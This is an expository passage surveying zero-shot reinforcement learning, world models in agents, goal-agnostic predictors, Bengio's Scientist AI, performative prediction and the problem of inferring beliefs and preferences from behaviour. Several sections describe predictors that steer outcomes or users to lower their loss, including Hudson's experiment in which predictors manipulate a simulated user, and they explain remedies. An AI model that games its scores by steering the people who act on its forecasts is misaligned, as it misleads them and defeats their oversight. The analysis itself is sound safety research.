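and takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. Substituting the approximation for $M$ into the sum of visits times rewards shows that this product is the action's estimated value. If the approximation were exact, the resulting policy would be optimal.

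For example, suppose the data contain equal numbers of visits to a kitchen, with $B=(1,0)$, and a bedroom, with $B=(0,1)$. If the owner gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the kitchen, $z$ is $(0.5,0)$. If $F$ is $(8,2)$ for turning left in the hall and $(2,8)$ for turning right, the values are 4 and 1, so the robot turns left. It needs only arithmetic to make this choice, with no new learning. This is an example of separation, and it doesn't require a model that the robot could run forward step by step.

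Touati, Rapin and Ollivier tested the approach on simulated bodies in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022). With good exploration data, it reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward, even though it didn't know its task during training. The approach doesn't do this exploration itself, so its performance depends on the data it is given. The list $z$ also has a limited length. If it contains 50 numbers and the world has 1,000 states, many different rewards will produce the same $z$ and so the same behaviour.

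By 2025, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues had extended the method to a much more complicated body. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, they trained a simulated humanoid that could imitate movements, reach poses and follow new rewards without retraining. They used recordings of human movement to steer the training towards human-like behaviour. So the system was trained without the rewards it would later be given, but its designers had a fairly good idea of what sort of behaviour people would ask for.

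### Must a versatile agent know how its world works?

A thermostat that stores how fast a room warms can use that rate to reach a new target temperature. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves roughly the converse. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who observes how it responds to those goals can recover a predictive model of its environment.

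Suppose a lift button works with an unknown probability $p$ each time somebody presses it. We give an agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then have the button work at most $k$ times in 100 presses, or turn right and then have it work more than $k$ times. A competent agent will choose the more likely option, so it turns right when $k$ is small and left when $k$ is large. If it switches at about 70, then $p$ must be about 0.7. We can therefore estimate $p$ by watching which way the agent turns, without pressing the button ourselves.

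The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. The agent must also be able to pursue goals made of up to $n$ successive parts, and its chance of achieving each must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, the recovered estimate of each transition probability $p$ is wrong by at most

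$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When $p=0.5$ and goals have up to 201 parts, a perfect agent's behavior determines $p$ to within 0.05. If the agent succeeds only half as often as possible, its behavior still determines $p$ to within about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that handle only one-step goals needn't contain a model of such probabilities.

"Contain" here means that the agent's behaviour determines the model. A table listing the right action for every goal would count as containing a model, although no part of it looks like a map. The forward-backward robot would also count if it were competent enough. So the theorem doesn't show that an agent must make predictions internally before it acts.

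The theorem supports learning before knowing the goal. It implies that agents trained on quite different sets of goals will end up with much of the same information if both sets are varied enough, so a learner can usefully gather that information first. However, the theorem doesn't establish how long this would take, and its assumptions exclude most situations in which a real agent would find learning difficult.

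### Does an agent's structure decide which goals it can learn?

Raj (2012), in *Evolution and the structure of learning agents*, argues that no learner of finite size can efficiently learn to achieve every goal in a sufficiently complex environment. Raj defines a goal as a pair of states, one to start from and one to reach. An agent learns a set of goals efficiently if the exploration it typically needs stays below a chosen limit. Raj holds that the agent must start with certain building blocks of information about its environment, called "microconcepts", to learn this efficiently, and that different sets of goals require different microconcepts. An agent without the right ones can acquire them only by blind trial and error, as evolution does.

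Raj illustrates how slow that would be. Suppose the smallest agent that can learn in 25 years what an average person learns in that time needs 400 million bits of built-in information. If evolution tests a billion agents at once and finds 30 useful bits in each generation, Raj's formula gives about 170 million years. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The total testing required grows exponentially with the number of bits that evolution must find together, so changing 30 to 40 would multiply it by several hundred.

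Raj states the underlying principles as hypotheses and doesn't prove them. Reward-free exploration is a possible counterexample, since one general method prepares the robot for every reward. However, somebody has to give that method a list of states, and the amount of exploration it needs grows with the square of the number of states. A room with 20 light switches has more than a million states, and the square of that is about a trillion. A robot that already knows the switches work independently can test them one at a time and finish in a few minutes. Raj has this sort of built-in information in mind, and it makes the thesis plausible for large environments.

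The example also suggests that the thesis ties built-in structure too closely to goals. Knowing that the switches are independent helps the robot whether its owner wants the desk lamp on, the whole room dark or any other pattern of lights. Other kinds of structure favour particular goals. A robot whose program records only how many lights are on can quickly learn to keep five lit, but it will never learn to light the desk.

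## Does a system trained only to predict have a goal?

Suppose the frost forecaster is a program that engineers trained by adjusting its parameters until its squared error was low. This doesn't imply that the program wants a low squared error. Farmers have bred wheat for high yields for thousands of years, but wheat plants don't try to increase their yields.

Training selects the program for low loss, but the program would *pursue* low loss only if it chose its outputs for their effect on the loss. For instance, a frost-forecasting program that pursued low loss might try to get itself transferred to Singapore, where it never freezes and a forecast of 0% is always right. A program that was only selected for low loss would forecast the chance of frost wherever it was.

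The forum post *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* makes a similar distinction in its comments, between an agent that performs Bayesian inference and one that wants to perform it. The second might gather more and more computers to do more inference. A commenter asked how anybody could observe the difference, since an agent might act indifferent because it wants to look indifferent. The *FAQ*'s reply is that the difference lies in what the system does as a means to an end, and that a system that never does such things in any circumstances counts as indifferent, however it works inside. This definition is reasonable but hard to apply as a test, because an observer only ever sees some of the circumstances.

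### The case for indifference

The post calls a system *goal agnostic* if it meets two conditions. The best description of the system as an agent must give it no unconditional preferences about the outside world, only preferences about which output goes with which input. And a random sample of its behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser.

The post explains the need for the second condition with two imaginary machines. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. If somebody puts both in one box with a switch to choose between them, the box has no unconditional preferences, because what it does depends on the switch. But half of the switch's positions are disastrous. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, is like a box whose switch has an enormous number of positions, because every possible opening text is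 a setting. The post's example has $10^{500}$ positions with DevilBot at only one, though this number is an illustration, not an estimate.

A predictor can still produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. If the opening text is the record of a chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner, a good predictor will continue it with strong moves for one side and blunders for the other. The grandmaster in the text is trying to win, but the predictor has no preference about who wins. Goal agnosticism therefore doesn't make a system safe, because a user can ask for a dangerous character as easily as for a chess player. One commenter added that a very capable system with no preferences would have no motive to check its work for disastrous side effects.

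Training a program to predict could leave it indifferent to its effects on the world. If some part of the program starts choosing outputs for their effects, the error goes up whenever its choice differs from the best prediction, and training weakens that part. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that if training rewards only prediction, nothing offsets this pressure. The post's author replies that even training on fixed data might produce a reasoner with an objective of its own. The commenter's argument is a good reason to expect indifference, but it doesn't rule out a program that predicts well throughout training because doing so serves another goal.

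### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes building an indifferent predictor called Scientist AI. They say an agent has three properties: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence and restricts the other two. The system may output only its best estimate of a probability, so it cannot choose between answers.

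Bengio launched an organisation called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with 40 million dollars from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), makes the design much more specific.

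In this version, engineers first label the training data. If a company says that its product is safe, they record that the company said so, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the product is safe. This is meant to stop the system from imitating people. When somebody writes "I don't want to die", the system should treat the sentence as evidence about the writer, not as a pattern to copy.

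The engineers then keep the dataset fixed and train the Predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for those data. Training may not reward or select a Predictor because of what would happen after its release, so the engineers can't save several versions and keep the one that is most accurate in use. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariant* training. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers, and separate code uses those answers to block outputs that seem too dangerous.

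Training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, so the paper also gives a bound on that probability:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, among those that random initialisation could produce. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous at every level of loss, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000.

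The arithmetic is easy, but the two numbers are hard to know. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because a serious disaster would require the Predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards such coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large if dangerous Predictors happened to share some trait that training favours. The bound also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. The case is so far theoretical, and the paper lists requirements for the labelling step but gives no algorithm for it.

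### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of frost has no effect on the weather. But if a respected forecaster announces that savers will probably rush to withdraw their money from a bank, they probably will. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictions that influence their own outcomes, and distinguished two standards for them. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes after somebody publishes the predictions of a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on the outcomes that it causes itself:

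$$\theta_{PS}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta_{PS})).$$

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have had a lower loss on the outcomes that *that* model would have caused:

$$\theta_{PO}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta)).$$

Suppose the chance of a run on a bank this year is 5% if the published forecast is below one half, and 70% otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 70% are then both correct and stable. When a forecast equals the true probability $p$, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.21 for the 70% forecast, so only the 5% forecast is optimal.

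Suppose an update rule treats the outcome as given. Each year it compares the forecast with how often runs happened at many similar banks, and moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards that frequency. A forecast that starts at 20% drifts down to 5%, and one that starts at 90% drifts down to 70%. The rule doesn't rank these two endpoints. Once the forecast is 70%, runs happen at 70% of the banks, and the records don't show that a forecast of 5% would also have been right. As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, the data that a stable predictor produces can't refute it. The lack of a ranking can be harmful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where methods for finding stable models reach the model with the *highest* expected loss.

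A rule that counts the forecast's effects would compare an error of 0.0475 with one of 0.21 and choose the 5% forecast. To do this, it would have to try forecasts above and below 50%, or have a model of how savers react. Following the slope of the error wouldn't be enough, because a small change to a forecast of 70% doesn't affect the savers.

Selecting the 5% forecast is welcome in this example because nobody wants a bank run, but the rule selects it only because calm savers are easier to predict. If savers were so nervous that a high forecast made a run 99% likely, a forecast of 99% would have an expected error of 0.0099, and the rule would select that forecast and cause the run.

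The forecast with the best score may not even be honest. Suppose instead that the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast $q$, so that $p=0.2+0.5q$. The only self-consistent forecast is 40%. Substituting this $p$ into the formula for expected squared error gives

$$(q-p)^2+p(1-p)=0.2+0.1q,$$

which is lowest at $q=0$. A forecaster who says that a run is impossible gets an expected error of 0.20, although a run then happens one time in five. The honest forecaster gets 0.24. Squared error is a proper loss, but proper losses guarantee honesty only when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, studied this problem in general and found that aiming for stability does encourage self-consistent forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*,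 similarly connect self-consistent forecasts with update rules that ignore a forecast's effects.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% is far too high because the patient then gets the care, and a forecast of 20% is far too low because the patient doesn't. A rule that treats outcomes as given will keep moving its forecast back and forth across the threshold. With squared error, the best score comes from a forecast of exactly 70%, which has an expected error of 0.13. Patients of this type then get no extra care, so their risk of death stays at 90%, the higher of the two possible levels.

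### Where the incentive comes from

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people worry that a prediction machine will start making its own prophecies come true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to the story, imagines operators who keep asking such a machine the same question. Each time, the machine treats its previous answer as one more fact about the world and revises its prediction, until the answer stops changing. The machine has then found a self-fulfilling prophecy without looking for one and without any model of itself.

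All of the bank examples use squared error, so the loss alone can't determine whether a forecaster has an incentive to steer events. It also matters whether the forecast can affect the outcome. A frost forecast doesn't affect whether frost occurs, so even a forecaster that pursued low error on each night's forecast could do no better than report the true probability.

What the training procedure holds fixed also matters. The yearly update rule holds savers' behaviour fixed when calculating how to change the forecast, but the forecast's effect on savers can still influence selection at another stage. Suppose a ministry tests two programs in similar regions, one that forecasts 5% and one that forecasts 70%, and both are right about their own region. If the ministry keeps the program with the lower error, it has selected a program for its effect on savers, even though neither program took that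 effect into account. This is why Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions by their accuracy after release.

The period over which the error is summed can also create an incentive. Suppose only the regulator sees the forecast, so it can't affect this year's savers, and the chance of a run is 5% every year. If the forecast is 100%, the regulator will close the bank at the end of the year. An honest forecast of 5% has an expected error of 0.0475 a year. A forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.95 this year and none afterwards, because the bank will have closed. The honest forecast therefore has the lower expected error over one year, but the false alarm has the lower total over more than 20 years.

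Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to steer events even if nobody deliberately trains it on the effects of its forecasts. The predictor might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Competition between predictors might favour those that influence events. Developers might use a training method that doesn't follow the slope of the loss. A predictor that learned only from historical records might also generalise badly once people start to act on its forecasts.

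### Taking the incentive away

One remedy is to score a forecast only when nobody has read it, which Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed for AI systems that answer questions. The hospital could withhold one forecast in every hundred, chosen at random after the program has produced it, and train the program only on those. An unread forecast can't change a patient's treatment, so the best forecast for the patients in Hudson's example is 90%. That number becomes false once a doctor reads it and provides the extra care, but it shows the doctor which patients need help.

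The drawbacks are considerable. The program learns from only one patient in a hundred, and that patient goes without care that would have reduced the risk of death from 90% to 20%. The forecast also describes what would happen if nobody read it, which isn't always what people want to know. For example, a bank that is about to publish a forecast needs to know what will happen afterwards.

Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action, such as "90% without extra care, 20% with it". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that separate forecasts can be correct where no single forecast would be, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. This suits a hospital choosing between two treatments better than a bank, where the action is what thousands of savers decide to do.

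Conditional forecasts create a new incentive for false forecasts, however, because the hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it chooses. If the program forecasts accurately, the hospital gives extra care and the expected squared error is 0.16. If the program instead forecasts a 95% risk with extra care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care and the expected error is only 0.09. Hudson solves this by having two or more programs compete, with each scored against the average of the others. If two programs both forecast 90% without extra care, they tie whenever the hospital withholds it, so neither gains from steering the hospital towards the case that is easier to predict. And if one program gives a false forecast for extra care, the other can give an accurate one, have the hospital act on it and score higher.

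Hudson proves that this works when all the programs have the true probabilities and none can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Real programs will have less information. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks which restaurant to choose but not what to order, so the program can still influence the choice of dish.

Bengio and colleagues instead separate the forecast from the decision to publish it. Their Predictor treats publication as an intervention, an outside change whose effects it can estimate, but those effects never feed back into the same training run. A published forecast $q$ of an event $y$ should satisfy

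$$q=Q(y\mid x,\text{do}(\text{publish }q)),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and $x$ is the background information. If both 5% and 70% satisfy this, separate code chooses between them by criteria that people have written down and can inspect. This puts the choice where people can see it, but somebody still has to make a value judgement.

One of their examples also shows why self-consistency isn't enough. A number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct. A forecaster could say 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and drive the number to 10 without ever being wrong. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because it must treat mirror-image futures alike, so any pull towards 10 on one side of zero requires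 an equal pull towards $-10$ on the other. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't prevent steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

### An experiment with steering

Hudson tested the competitive scheme in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated user received a forecast for every action and was more likely to choose actions that seemed to lead to better results. Hudson trained the predictors with a standard loss but included each forecast's effect on the user's choice when calculating the parameter updates.

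Without competition, the predictors learned to influence the user to choose predictable actions, which made them more accurate about whichever action the user chose. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. Predictors that competed stayed accurate across all the actions, and the user's results improved for longer and reached a higher level.

Hudson also tested predictors that had already learned to steer. Training them without counting their effects on the user reduced the steering. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced it faster and further.

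These results are good evidence that a predictor will learn to steer if its training counts the effects of its forecasts. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary predictors, since Hudson built the incentive into the training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) covers the more usual case, in which researchers trained language models to forecast news events that had already been resolved. Five proper losses produced forecasters that behaved differently, but none of the forecasts could affect the events. To find out whether such a forecaster would start to steer once people relied on it, researchers would have to let its forecasts influence real decisions and compare the results with those of forecasts nobody read.

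## Can what an agent believes be told apart from what it wants?

We can compare a program's stated probability of frost with the weather, but with most agents we see only what they do. A woman who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or think it unlikely but hate getting wet. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to have found a way to separate beliefs from desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage proved that if a person's preferences among possible actions satisfy certain axioms, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility, with a unique set of probabilities.

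However, the probabilities are unique only if we make a further assumption about utility. A rival theory, which requires fewer preferences, often doesn't give unique probabilities.

### Turning the arrows

Savage treated beliefs as being about states of the world and desires as being about outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker dropped this distinction. In their theory, as Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, describes it, people have preferences among events, such as having a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on the chance of cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on the chance of drowning. Every event divides further in this way, so its utility is always an average. If $A$ and $B$ can't both happen,

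$$U(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Let $P$ be an event's probability and $Q$ its probability times its utility. We can draw each event as an arrow from the origin of a graph, with $P$ on the horizontal axis and $Q$ on the vertical axis. The arrow's slope, $Q/P$, is the event's utility, so the agent prefers whichever event has the greater slope. To combine two events that can't both happen, we add their arrows.

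If we turn all the arrows through the same angle and they all still point to the right, their order from lowest to highest slope doesn't change, so the preferences stay the same. But the arrows' horizontal coordinates change, so the probabilities change.

For example, a traveller at a fork thinks that two worlds are equally likely. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to badlands full of bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth 0.5. The traveller hasn't decided which way to go, and gives each path a probability of one half. A turn of 30 degrees anticlockwise changes the coordinates to

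$$P'=P\cos30^\circ-Q\sin30^\circ,\qquad Q'=P\sin30^\circ+Q\cos30^\circ.$$

| Event | $P$ | $Q$ | Utility | $P'$ | $Q'$ | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Right path, Left World (badlands) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.51 |
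| Left path | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Right path | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The traveller goes left in both cases. (The new probabilities add up to only 0.87, but stretching every arrow by the same factor corrects this without changing any slope.) In the original description, the choice of path is not evidence about which world the traveller is in. In the new one, going left is evidence of Right World, since the probability of Left World is then 0.09 out of 0.37, or about 25%, compared with about 69% after going right. So the second traveller is less hopeful about finding the golden city, but values it much more.

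Bolker proved exactly which changes of this kind are possible. As Broome reports, the new values must have the form

$$P'=cQ+dP,\qquad Q'=aQ+bP,\qquad U'=\frac{aU+b}{cU+d},$$

where $ad-bc$ is positive, every possible event keeps a positive probability, and the event that something or other happens has a probability of 1.

The golden city's arrow starts at 45 degrees, so we can turn the picture anticlockwise by any angle under 45 degrees without making that arrow vertical. If some events had arbitrarily high utilities and others had arbitrarily low ones, some arrows would be arbitrarily close to straight up and others to straight down. We then couldn't turn the picture in either direction, so the probabilities would be fixed. In the formula, $cU+d$ can't stay positive for all such utilities unless $c$ is zero.

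This correctly resolves the ambiguity, but it gives an observer very little help, because utilities must be unbounded in both directions and no finite list of choices could show that they are. Broome also complains that nobody has given an intuitive account of such preferences.

A better way to choose between the two descriptions is to ask about gambles. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the traveller gets the golden city or the badlands. In the original description, this gamble is worth 0 on average, so the traveller would prefer the village at 0.5. In the second, it is worth 1.73, so the traveller would prefer the gamble to the village at 1.51. Broome explains that theories like Savage's determine probabilities more tightly because they include preferences about all such gambles. But this gamble is causally impossible, because a coin can't put a city at the end of a path. Jeffrey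 thought the main advantage of his theory was that people don't have to consider causally impossible gambles. People can still answer questions about imaginary gambles, but someone who only watches the traveller walk can't ask such questions.

We could also require the path to be independent of the world, as Savage's theory does. In this example, only the original probabilities meet that requirement. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and objected to giving any probabilities to one's own actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* lists James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz as defenders of such probabilities. Independence is a reasonable assumption about travellers and cities, but it can be false. If you and your twin think alike and are each deciding whether to cooperate, your choice is evidence about your twin's.

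*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) defends the Jeffrey-Bolker approach because it lets an agent value events without having a utility for every complete description of the universe. Vanessa Kosoy replied that the theory doesn't explain how the agent should revise those values when it observes something new. This is a serious gap if we want to use the theory as an account of learning.

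### When money is worth less in the rain

Even in Savage's theory, there is a simpler way to exchange beliefs for desires. Suppose the woman with the umbrella thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. A dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to her, any walk with an umbrella is worth 6, and getting wet is worth 0, so taking the umbrella is worth 6 and leaving it at home is worth 5.

Now double the weight she gives to rain and rescale, so that rain has a probability of 2/3 and dry weather 1/3. Then halve the utility of everything that happens in the rain. The umbrella is now worth

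$$\tfrac23\times3+\tfrac13\times6=4,$$

and leaving it at home is worth 3.33. Both values have fallen by a third, so she still takes the umbrella. The same thing would happen to the value of any other action we added.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. If $p(s)$ is the original probability of state $s$, we can choose any other probabilities $q(s)$, provided that none is zero, and let the utility of outcome $x$ in that state be

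$$u_s(x)=\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x).$$

The probabilities cancel when we calculate expected utility, so every action keeps its value.

Utility now depends on the state as well as the outcome. A walk with an umbrella is worth 6 in dry weather but 3 in the rain. Savage's axioms allow this because they constrain only preferences, and the woman's preferences are the same under both descriptions. This is true even of the two axioms that seem to rule it out. One requires people to rank outcomes in the same order in every state they consider possible, and the other requires that the event they would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls state-independent utility a "convention" that the axioms do not imply.

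A currency example shows how arbitrary this convention can be. Suppose a dollar will be worth one euro if the government wins an election and half a euro if it loses. A trader is indifferent between a bet that pays ten euros if the government wins and one that pays ten euros if it loses. An observer who assumes that a euro is always worth the same to the trader infers that the two results are equally likely. If the bets paid ten dollars instead, the trader would prefer the bet on a win, because ten dollars would be worth only five euros after a loss. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the trader infers that a win is twice as likely as a loss. Each observer can explain all the trader's bets in both currencies.

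In a letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In the version in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015), the husband is a surgeon, and the wife asks a decision theorist to find out his opinion of her chances by offering him bets. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but money would be worth only half as much to him without her. He will be indifferent between 50 euros if she lives and 100 euros if she dies, so the decision theorist concludes that he puts her chance of surviving at two in three. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he will never bet on her death, and the decision theorist concludes that he is certain she will live. In both cases, his preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

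At least some reactions do violate the axioms. If his wife's death would make him more cautious, the utility of $x$ euros might be $x$ if she lives and $\sqrt{x}$ if she dies. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that the operation will succeed within an hour and a 50% chance that she will die. With a prize of 100 euros, he would rather bet on the success than on her death, because the bets have expected utilities of 10 and 5. With a prize of 9 euros, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, so his preference reverses. The decision theorist can detect the violation from these choices, but the husband isn't being irrational. Baccelli therefore denies that these axioms are requirements of rationality, and notes that insurance economists routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health.

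A defender of Savage could describe the outcomes in more detail, as "100 euros as a widower" and "100 euros with my wife alive". But Savage's method compares the same outcome across different states, and nobody can be a widower while his wife is alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar oddity, an action that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains.

It is still sensible to assume state-independent utility for small bets on a coin that nobody cares about, because it would be strange if money were worth half as much to somebody after heads. But we know this from our general experience of people, not from how this particular person bets. The assumption is much harder to justify for an event that matters to the person, such as the operation.

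There are some exceptions in which choices do reveal more. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of passing an exam after betting on a pass, but only a 30% chance after betting on a fail, because the bet affects how hard the student works. To change the description as before, we would multiply the probabilities of passing and failing by some weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and divide the utilities by the same weights. The new probabilities have to add up to one after either bet:

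$$0.8w_1+0.2w_2=1,\qquad 0.3w_1+0.7w_2=1.$$

The only solution is $w_1=w_2=1$, which changes nothing. The woman with the umbrella can't influence the weather, so we get only one equation, $0.5w_1+0.5w_2=1$, which has many solutions.

Baccelli proves a general version of this and shows that it also covers some people who don't maximise ordinary expected utility. For example, someone who judges each option by the most pessimistic of several probability estimates will also use different probabilities for different options. These results depend on strong assumptions. The student must not mind the effort, and the value of money may depend on the exam result but not on which bet the student made. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) adds that even ordinary expected-utility preferences can be described using probabilities that depend on the action, as in the traveller's second description.

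### When the agent may be making mistakes

So far we have assumed that the agent always chooses well by its own standards. If we drop that assumption, a man who keeps losing at chess to his daughter may want to win but be choosing his moves badly, or he may want to lose and be choosing them well.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the general form of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly must find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

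There is such a pair for every possible reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
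- Both of these are reversed, so the person gets −1 for following $\pi$ and always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

None of these is a sensible account of a chess player, so we might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program) and show that this preference doesn't exclude them. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to the program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 500, then each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,500 bits.

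A similar argument applies to the opposite of any sensible explanation. If $(p,R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. The two minus signs cancel, and they add very little to the length of the description. We can therefore explain the behaviour of a man who wants to win almost as simply by saying that he wants to lose and plans backwards.

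The word "almost" matters because, if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, as in Solomonoff induction, ten extra bits make a pair about 1,000 times less likely. If people's real desires and habits of thought were the shortest way to generate their behaviour, the shortest program for a degenerate pair might contain those desires and habits, plus a few instructions for disguising them. In that case, a preference for simplicity would favour the true pair.

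Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to claim that a sensible pair is much *more* complex than the degenerate ones. They argue for this but don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify how far each purchase departs from what the person really wants, whereas a degenerate pair can just record the purchases. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and the same person may judge their own values differently when questions are asked in a different order. These are good reasons to think a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The claim also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible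 pair has a very short name.

In practice, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observing behaviour. An observer who wants to infer preferences has to start with some of these assumptions.

### Knowing half of the answer

Some ambiguity remains even if we know exactly how the agent plans. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an unlimited record of expert behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to changes of the form

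$$\Phi(s)-\beta\,\mathbb E[\Phi(s')],$$

where $\Phi$ gives each state any number we like, $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is the factor by which the agent discounts the future at each step. Suppose a commuter walks from the office to a bus stop and then goes home, with $\beta=0.9$. One reward function pays 10 points for getting home and nothing else. Another pays 9 points for reaching the bus stop, charges 10 for walking back to the office, and pays nothing for getting home. The direct journey is worth 9 points under both. If the commuter goes back to the office once and then sets out again, the journey is worth 7.29 under both.

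Conversely, an observer can know what an agent wants but not enough about its beliefs to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and correctly believes that the first works for 60% of patients and the second for 40%. The patients then start taking another drug, which fixes their blood pressure. Under one world model that fits all the earlier data, the first treatment now works for 80% of patients and the second for 20%. Under another, the first works for 40% and the second for 80%. An observer who has seen only the earlier treatments and their results can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

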